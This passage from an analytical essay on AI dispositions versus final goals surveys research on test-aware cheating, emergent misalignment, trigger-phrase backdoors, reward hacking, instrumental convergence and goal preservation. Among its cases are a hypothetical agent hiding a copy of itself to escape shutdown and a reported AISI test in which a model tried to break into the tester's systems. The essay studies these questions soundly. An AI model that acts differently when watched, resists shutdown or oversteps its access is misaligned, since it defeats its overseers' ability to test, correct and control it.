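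Capability can also affect the measurements directly, by helping a model recognize a test. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

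peralice calls the result very tentative. It came from a few days' work on one environment, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested that the added line would be especially revealing there. Still, it illustrates why a single cheating rate isn't a disposition. The response function that Voudouris and colleagues use counts signs of monitoring as part of the context, and Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often at one value of that feature as at the other. The added line also widened the gap between the two versions from 23 to 46 percentage points, so how much more honest the newer model looks depends on what the tester tells it.

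On peralice's wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, while Gray Swan found the two models tied at 4.1%. So two tests of what sounds like the same propensity can give different results for which model has more of it. If the most capable models behave best partly because they more often recognize that they are being tested, published figures will overstate any link between intelligence and good conduct.

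AISI points out that even if more capable models cheat no more often, the consequences of their cheating could be worse, because they may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat might only have searched the web for the answer.

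### Whether dispositions come in bundles

A disposition profile lists propensities separately, but engineers may not be able to change one without changing others. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this.

Researchers took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what it thought about humans and AIs. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers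 to these questions.

In the experiment's controls, a model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code alone was not the cause. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and it did not become misaligned either. Since only the apparent intention behind the insecure code differed, the disposition that spread to other subjects was evidently something like a willingness to harm the person asking, rather than a habit of writing bad code.

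Another control shows that a model can have some harmful dispositions without having others. Betley and colleagues compared their model, which was trained on insecure code, with one that had learned to comply with harmful requests. The second model agreed to such requests far more often, but seldom gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model usually refused openly harmful requests, but volunteered harmful answers to users who hadn't asked for anything harmful.

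They also trained a model on insecure code that appeared only when the user's message contained a particular trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent, so someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have thought it harmless. This model is a real example of the construction by cases, because the same weights behave like a decent assistant after most histories and like a malicious one after the rest.

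Later work has tried to explain why narrow training affects behavior so broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity before and after such training. Several patterns became more active, and one, which they call a "toxic persona", controlled the misbehavior most strongly. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough to restore its good behavior. On this explanation, a model trained on a great deal of human writing already represents many kinds of character. When it learns from examples of an assistant that secretly sabotages its users, the simplest adjustment is to act more like a character who would do that.

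In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful medical advice to test whether a model could learn to give bad advice about medicine while behaving well on everything else. It could, but only if they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. General misalignment needed a smaller change to the model's weights to fit the training examples, and it was more stable when they disturbed those weights slightly.

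This is the clearest evidence so far against the reading that no profile takes extra effort to produce. A model that deceives patients but is otherwise kind takes more effort to produce than one that is generally unkind. But the extra effort comes from combining one disposition with another, not from combining a disposition with intelligence. A defender of the dispositional version can accept that some dispositions naturally go together, and that some profiles are much easier to train than others, while still holding that capability favors none of them.

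The bundles could even favor benevolence. If teaching a model one kind of malice makes it malicious in general, teaching it one kind of honesty might make it honest in general, and developers might get a good profile without specifying every part of it. But the same mechanism makes good profiles fragile. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A company that accidentally rewards cheating may therefore damage dispositions it didn't mean to change.

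*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, describes models that learned to exploit flaws in programming tasks and then became deceptive in other settings. When the training instructions said that exploiting the flaws was acceptable, the models still learned to do it, but the misbehavior largely did not spread. This agrees with the control in which users had asked for insecure code. Which dispositions go together seems to depend on how a model interprets an action as well as on the action itself.

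Current models also show that good dispositions don't always come together. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's test, but Artificial Analysis gives it a hallucination rate of 59%, a measure of how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models, which cheated more than OpenAI's, were among the best at resisting instructions an attacker had hidden in material they were reading. That resistance may be partly a capability, since a model has to notice the trick. Ranking models from best to worst behaved would require deciding how much each kind of conduct matters.

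The same measure of guessing makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index, so the capability scores in the earlier table also slightly reflect conduct. The overlap would be larger in an index that gave more weight to reliability, and a researcher who correlated that index with honesty would partly be correlating honesty with itself.

### Training different characters into one model

The most direct way to avoid the developer-effort confound is to train several characters into the same model and measure capability before and after. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Character Training* with three fairly small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, giving each model eleven characters in turn. Some characters concerned style, such as humor and sarcasm. Others, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one, had more to do with how the model treats people.

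The researchers began each character with a short list of first-person statements describing it. A larger model answered questions while following the list, and a smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The researchers then trained the smaller model on reflections it wrote about its character and conversations it held with itself. The finished models kept to their characters better under hostile prompting than models that had only been told to play a role. This makes the result more relevant to dispositions than the experiment by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who shifted propensities with prompts that another prompt could reverse.

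The training had little or no effect on general capability, as measured by common benchmarks. The caring and malevolent versions of a model began with the same knowledge and went through the same procedure, so a difference in developers' effort can't explain why they behaved differently, as it could in a comparison between companies. At this level of capability, then, malevolence is possible and seems about as hard to train as kindness, which supports both the possibility reading and the no-extra-cost reading.

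The experiment doesn't test the upscalability claim. Its models were much less capable than the ones in Gray Swan's table, and common benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, which give character few chances to affect performance. A malevolent model might do worse at a year-long project that needed other people's trust. Each model also acquired nearly all its knowledge before it acquired its character, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a system that was malevolent from the start would have learned as much.

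*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a newer method that separates conduct from capability during training. If developers penalize the cheating that an automatic monitor catches, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. GRAFT still uses a monitor, but when the monitor detects a cheat, training on that attempt updates only a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training.

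In their experiments, this prevented cheating, sometimes even kinds the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the task. If the tendency to cheat had depended on the same parameters as the skill, deleting that tendency should have damaged the skill too. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors, so the separation may be less clean in a large model. They also had to arrange the separation deliberately, which suggests that ordinary training tends to leave skill and conduct mixed even where engineers could have kept them apart.

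## What is lost without final goals, and whether capability brings goals back

Gray Swan's figures show how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, but they can't be used to predict whether the same agent would resist its owners' attempts to switch it off. Someone who knew the agent's final goal could at least make a reasoned guess. Writers on AI risk have relied on final goals to predict what a machine would seek as a means to its goal, whether it would let anyone change it, and how it would behave in untested circumstances. The dispositional version of the orthogonality thesis doesn't assume a final goal, so its defenders have to justify these predictions in some other way or give them up.

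### Survival and resources

Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Survival is his simplest example. If an agent has a goal that lies some way in the future, and could act later to make it more likely, it has a reason to survive, even if its designers gave it no wish to survive for its own sake.

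Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 10% chance if its owners switch it off tonight. If hiding a copy of itself on another computer gives it a 50% chance of continuing to run, doing so raises its chance of success from 10% to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. The calculation is the same whether the goal is curing malaria or making paperclips. Money, computing power and influence also make most goals easier to reach, so agents with most goals have a similar reason to acquire them.

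Bostrom claims only that instrumental convergence holds for a wide range of goals and situations, and exceptions are easy to find. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, mentions an airline passenger who would rather land somewhere else but has no reason to seize the controls because he or she can't fly. In a reply, someone imagines a superintelligent child who wants to eat as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes and cares about nothing after that, so taking over the world's candy factories would waste the child's time.

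Suppose a translation system has a list of dispositions instead of a goal. It translates accurately, asks about ambiguous sentences, and warns the user before translating a threat. It learns that its owners will switch it off at noon. Bostrom's argument doesn't apply, because the 60% and the 10% are chances of reaching a goal, and this system has none. It would translate more sentences accurately if it ran all afternoon, but it is disposed only to translate sentences accurately when they arrive, not to make more arrive, just as a fragile glass does nothing to bring about the blow that would break it.

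The system's disposition profile includes what it would do if it learned of the shutdown, since a profile covers every condition. It might keep translating or hide a copy of itself. But we can't derive this response from the rest of the profile, so we would have to test it.

### Resistance to change

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its final goal, because it is more likely to reach the goal if its future self still has it. He thinks that for software agents, which can copy themselves, protecting the goal matters even more than survival. A paperclip maximizer that has already started a copy of itself loses little if someone shuts it down, but it would lose a lot if someone changed the copy's goal.

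He allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might discard part of a complicated goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. The argument has some force, since a machine that stops caring about paperclips on Tuesday isn't neglecting any goal it has on Wednesday. But on Monday it still ranks its plans by how many paperclips they produce, and it can predict that the change would mean fewer. We might therefore expect it to prevent the change, even if it wouldn't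 be irrational to let it happen.

A system with only dispositions may not rank its plans by how well they serve a final goal. If it is polite, we can't infer whether it would try to keep later versions of itself polite. That helps engineers who want to correct a bad system, but it also means that a decent system may not resist someone who wants to train its decency out.

### New situations

If we know an agent's utility function, we can use it to predict what the agent will do in new situations. The walker with the umbrella wants above all to arrive dry with free hands, so if a friend offers her a lift to the door, we can predict that she will accept and leave the umbrella at home. Someone who knew only that she takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half couldn't predict how she would respond to the offer. Similarly, if we know that a grandmaster wants to win, we can predict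 that she will beat a beginner, even if we can't predict any of her moves.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. We could rely on its designers' intentions, if they were competent enough to give it the goal they chose. We could rely on its resemblance to a human, if they made it by copying a human brain. Or we could work out which steps would help with almost any goal. The dispositional version keeps weaker forms of the first two methods. If a company has trained a system to refuse bribes, we have some reason to expect it to refuse a new kind of bribe. A network trained on human writing may respond to a strange situation roughly as a person would. But the third method fails, and it is the only one that works for a machine we know almost nothing about.

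In practice we lose less than this suggests, because nobody can read off the utility function of a trained network, if it has one. Response functions also allow some prediction. If we know how often an accounting system misreports profits under moderate and heavy pressure, we can guess that its rate under intermediate pressure falls between those two rates, but we can't use them to guess what it would do if someone threatened to delete it.

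### The missing premise in the argument for catastrophe

The usual argument that AI could permanently take control from humans goes roughly like this. First, a highly capable machine need not be benevolent. Second, almost any final goal would give it a reason to gain power and to stop people from interfering. Third, a capable enough machine would succeed. The dispositional version of the thesis supports the first claim and doesn't affect the third, but it doesn't support the second. A machine that doesn't care whether people drink poison may also make no effort to gain power over them.

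Such a machine could still do terrible damage, like the waterworks that silences its alarms. But if it doesn't resist, people can switch it off once they notice the damage. Anyone who expects people to lose that option needs a separate reason to think a capable machine would seek power.

### A propensity to gain power

A machine might gain power simply because it tends to, as some people do. The dispositional version of the thesis implies that a highly capable system could have a strong tendency of this kind. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems do.

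In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this in language models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these states and used each model's choices to calculate its utility for every state. They also scored how much power each state would give an AI. Weak and strong models had about the same moderate preference for non-coercive power. More capable models tended to oppose coercive power more strongly, although a few still favored it.

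This is mildly reassuring, but a model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from its conduct. A tendency to gain power is also different from the power-seeking that Bostrom predicts. He remarks that people don't normally have a "drive" to fill out tax returns, but do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. A machine that sought power as a means to a goal would get as much as the goal required, and might hide what it was doing or give some power up if that helped. A machine with only a tendency to gain power might ask for every permission it could get, whether or not it needed them, and return them when told to. That would be a nuisance, perhaps a serious one, but testers would be more likely to notice it.

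### Steering toward outcomes

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine can be dangerous whether or not it truly wants anything. A chess program defends its queen as if it wanted to win, and its opponent has to respond to those moves whatever is happening inside the program. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training on difficult tasks to produce more of this behavior, because systems that keep finding ways around obstacles succeed more often.

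This suggestion fits the dispositional version well, because steering toward an outcome is itself a disposition. It is much like the disposition in Armstrong's test, where an agent has a goal if it reaches similar results from very different starting points. The suggestion also brings back instrumental convergence, since a system that overcomes most obstacles to some result will tend to overcome an attempt to switch it off if that attempt is one of the obstacles.

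It is hard to show that the attempt is one of those obstacles. A chess program can answer almost any threat on the board, but does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. So the argument requires evidence that capable systems work around a wide range of obstacles, including the people in charge of them. There is a little such evidence, including the AISI test in which a model given an impossible task tried to get into AISI's own systems. How much power a system would need also depends on the task. Booking a restaurant table takes very little, and one commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that instrumental convergence has strong implications only when the task is very difficult.

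Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models used their abilities to achieve a goal that someone had given them. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by several percent. To find out what each model was able to do, the researchers had it estimate the height of a single block as a separate task, then simulated the towers it would have built from estimates of that quality. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimeters. If a model estimates heights well enough to average 16.8 but actually averages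 16.2, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Most of the eight Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in early 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to get it to make full use of its abilities.

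The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable propensity. It was also not closely related to capability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had specified, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. The dispositional version of the thesis would lead us to expect this, since it allows a very capable system to have little inclination to use its capabilities.

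These models were much weaker than the agents in Gray Swan's tests, though, and companies that sell agents for long jobs have a strong incentive to train them to use their full abilities. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how models pursued goals set by a prompt, not whether the models had goals of their own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends examining a model's internal activity as well as its behavior, because a model that consistently fails may have the goal but lack the skill.

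### Whether capability creates pressure toward coherence

Another possibility is that a system with a jumble of tendencies becomes more like a utility maximizer as it gets more capable. The argument for this usually starts from examples of waste, like the collector who paid three dollars to end up with the stamp he started with. An agent that isn't maximizing some utility function will sometimes lose things it values for nothing. A very capable agent would notice these losses and change to avoid them.

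Shah objected that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so requiring an agent to maximize one excludes nothing, not even a lifetime of twitching. In the AI Impacts article, Katja Grace replied with the example of an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. The program then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership provided. Some utility function fits this sequence of purchases exactly. But if the program actually prefers saving money and getting a better membership, and weighs these differently from one choice to the next, it still has a reason to change.

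Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying a chat, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect only the second to drive off once its couple agree. In her view, the important question is how coherence changes the probability of different kinds of behavior, even if it rules none out. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones is more likely to become coherent by settling on 12 than by coming to value some exact sequence of red and blue balls. She expects most such changes to make agents waste less effort and so pursue outcomes more forcefully.

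AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, gives conditions that an agent must meet before the pressure can change it from within. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, expect a loss large enough to make fixing it worthwhile, respond by becoming more consistent instead of deciding that the loss was fine, and be able to alter its own preferences. Its makers or competitors might apply similar pressure from outside. Humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can't always be strong. Grace also accepts that the argument may not apply to a creature with no preferences beyond "a tendency to behave certain ways", which is the kind of system the dispositional version was meant to cover.

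Shah replied in the comments on the AI Impacts article that he had been arguing against a different claim, that being intelligent makes an agent care about things in the first place. He agreed that an agent that already cares about things, at least weakly and some of the time, might come to pursue them more consistently. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system would care about nothing, and he doubted that OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, cared about anything. Grace largely agreed. Neither claimed to know how strong the pressure is that turns weak goals into strong ones.

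Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought the idea of a real agent maximizing expected utility was unclear. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and they have something to do with real health, but an engineer trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible wouldn't learn much about livers. Grace's reply to Shah depends on preferences that exist inside the agent, apart from its behavior. But Ngo points out that when she has to say what counts as a preference, she suggests a tendency to produce certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behavior.

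Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that health points would greatly help doctors deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but did not accept that they would help anyone understand how a body works. His objection is a problem for anyone who wants to use coherence to get from dispositions to goals, because we can't say that a bundle of dispositions is under pressure to become consistent unless we know which of its features count as preferences that could conflict.

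### Thornley's objection

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the claim that mathematicians have proved the connection between waste and expected utility. The most frequently cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not involve losses. Other theorems do involve avoidable losses, but they either concern only an agent's beliefs or assume some of the axioms.

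Thornley concentrates on the axiom of completeness, which requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make them prefer it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps can't be represented as maximizing expected utility.

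An agent with this gap can avoid being exploited. Suppose it owns the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, which it doesn't consider worse, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, which it doesn't consider worse than the album. It has now lost a dollar for nothing, but it could have refused the second swap. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Since it gave up the egg with the dollar, it would refuse the egg without the dollar and keep the album. He shows that this policy protects an agent from every trap of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can plan ahead.

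The agent loses nothing by letting the egg with the dollar affect its second choice, even though that option is no longer available. A critic could call this habit odd, and perhaps it is, but Thornley's question is what advanced machines will do. The habit is also an example of a disposition that depends on history. Two agents holding the same album and facing the same offer might respond differently because of what each had turned down before.

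None of this shows that advanced systems will be safe. An agent that can't choose between an egg and an album may still prefer to stay switched on. Thornley shows only that mathematics doesn't by itself guarantee that a capable agent will have a utility function.

### What language models' preferences do

If capability brought coherent goals with it, we might see signs of this in language models. Mazeika and colleagues reported several. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that a language model chooses x over y is

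P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 73% of the time. Such utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. The largest models also had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of the triples tested.

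The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strong preferences. That looks like Bostrom's goal preservation, although the researchers say it doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

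Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether these preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote six variations of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome attractive and three with more. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. If a model has a coherent scale of values, then a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same rival. These are the percentages of comparisons in which that was so across all seven versions:

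| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the largest model was less coherent than the middle one, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved coherence more reliably than size did. This gives some support to the idea that a system becomes more consistent when it can examine its own choices, but much less to the idea that greater capability in general brings consistency.

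A consistent ranking need not motivate anything either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) calculated utilities for seven models in much the same way, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The prompts came in pairs, with one promising an outcome the model had ranked high and the other an outcome it had ranked low.

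Judges who couldn't see the prompts preferred the entry written for the better outcome 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The models were able to do better work, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. Entries written for a sponsor with a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor, so the models weren't ignoring the sponsor.

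This pattern is easy to describe as a set of dispositions: the models choose consistently when offered a choice, write better when asked to, and do poorer work for a harmful cause. A desire for the outcomes they rank highly would not easily explain it. However, the experiment covers only short pieces of writing, and an agent that works on its own for days might act on its preferences more.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence through mistakes. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a bias, while one that gives a different reading each time has variance. The researchers put at least 30 attempts at each question through a similar analysis, with

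error = bias² + variance

and defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A machine that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have mostly bias. One that failed in a different way on each attempt would have mostly variance, and would be a "hot mess".

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but, if anything, less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that future systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently.

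Their measure of incoherence can mislead because it is variance as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The large model's incoherence is 67% and the small model's is 40%, even though the large model is less biased and varies less from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging over several attempts reduces variance, and they expect other kinds of error correction to do the same. They add that their tasks rewarded the right thing. If developers reward the wrong thing, bias may come to make up most of the error as models improve.

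The results therefore don't support the simple claim that capability turns dispositions into goals. More capable models gave more consistent answers in one large study, but not in a newer one that used a stricter test, and their rankings had no detectable effect on how hard they worked. But all of these experiments examined fairly short tasks. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, goals should appear when developers train agents on long, difficult ones.

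### Agents that act from virtue

Some agents seem to have something between a list of dispositions and a final goal. A loyal friend sometimes organizes a birthday party and plans for it to go well, but loyalty isn't a result the friend is trying to bring about. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?* asks whether an AI with virtues like loyalty would seek power. If engineers try to build a machine that maximizes human flourishing and slightly miss, they might get one that maximizes something similar, "schmuman schmourishing", and taking over the world first might be the best way to do that. If they try to build a loyal friend and slightly miss, they get something similar to a loyal friend, a "schmoyal schmend", and it is much less obvious why that would take over the world.

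Some people answered that power is useful for virtue too, since an AI that valued equality could gain enormous power and then enforce equality on everyone. Another reply distinguishes two kinds of virtuous agent. The first works now to increase its ability to act virtuously in future, while the second acts virtuously now and accepts that it will have fewer opportunities later. Suppose an honest AI could tell one lie that would let it tell ten thousand important truths next year. Bostrom's argument would apply to the first kind of agent, which would lie, but not to the second, which wouldn't. Grietzer's rule, which limits how much future honesty can count, produces something close to the second kind.

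One commenter doubted that anyone could build a capable agent of the second kind. Choosing the act with the best expected consequences is a general method for turning intelligence into action, and the commenter had tried and failed to find another. Writing separate instructions for each situation a friend might face would avoid instrumental convergence, but the work would grow with the number of situations. Someone replied that virtue also requires intelligence, because a good friend has to foresee how a remark will be taken. The commenter agreed but still wanted to know what rule would turn the forecast into a choice.

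This objection is weaker against neural networks than against hand-written programs. Training can lead a network to behave reasonably in many situations that nobody listed, although nobody can state the rule it has learned. There is still the problem of predicting whether it would also behave reasonably in situations far from its training.

A virtuous agent's planning could also cause trouble. Another commenter observed that if engineers knew how to keep a planner serving loyalty, they could probably use the same technique to keep it serving humans, which is the problem they were trying to solve. The planner would need little power if loyalty called only for small tasks like organizing birthday parties, but it might need a great deal to protect a friend from every other AI in the world.

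In *Is there instrumental convergence for virtues?*, a reply holds that any agent as capable as a human must show some convergence, because general intelligence works by finding means that are useful for many ends. The pressure to converge might be weaker for virtues than for goals about outcomes. The reply's argument seems right for means such as learning, remembering and getting information. But someone can know that money is useful for almost everything and still not want an unlimited amount of it.

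*Aligning to Virtues*, a post that proposes training AI to have integrity, honor, kindness and dutifulness, suggests that goal preservation might also return in a new form. People who weigh consequences can talk themselves into a white lie more easily than people committed to honesty. The post therefore predicts that a virtuous AI will keep its character even when someone tries to train it to do harm. If so, a system could resist change without any final goal. But the same resistance could protect a trait that its makers instilled by mistake.

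Readers of the post raised other doubts. One said people agree that duty and honor are good only until they ask to whom the duty is owed and how many people will be killed for the sake of honor. Another would rather have aviation safety run by an AI that thinks hard about whether planes crash than by one with an admirable character. Someone replied that a superintelligence whose only objective was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes, along with everyone able to build more. The first reader called this a caricature. It is, but an honest administrator who never thinks about crashes is also a caricature. A sensible regulator would presumably care about crashes and also refuse to do certain things to prevent them.

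### Conduct that dispositions describe more simply

Some refusals are awkward to express as goals about outcomes. Suppose a bank has a system that never opens the safe unless two managers are present. If its goal were to minimize the number of times anyone opens the safe without two managers, it might lock out the staff, spy on them, or weld the door shut. The actual system does none of this, and it has still kept its rule if a burglar opens the safe. We can describe the system directly by its disposition, which is what it does and doesn't do when someone asks it to open the safe.

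A commenter on the LessWrong question gives a more abstract example, which we can picture as a weather station that publishes the temperature accurately. If the station's goal were to make the published figure match the temperature, it could succeed by publishing 20 degrees every day and heating the air around the thermometer. A station that only reports the temperature adjusts the figure without changing the temperature. Utility functions can describe this behavior under some conditions, but doing so is difficult in general.

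Habits and context-dependent behavior are also easier to describe as dispositions. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut much less often when peralice's prompt mentioned a benchmark. A response function only has to give the shortcut rates with and without that mention. Explaining the difference by final goals requires a further assumption, perhaps that the model wants to take shortcuts but also wants to look good in tests, and the rates don't show whether it wants either.

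For the same reason, a disposition is less useful than a final goal for predicting what a system will do in new circumstances. If we knew why the bank's system kept its rule, we might be able to work out what it would do if both managers appeared on a video call and ordered it to open the safe. If we know only that it has always waited for two managers in the room, we have to test it to find out.
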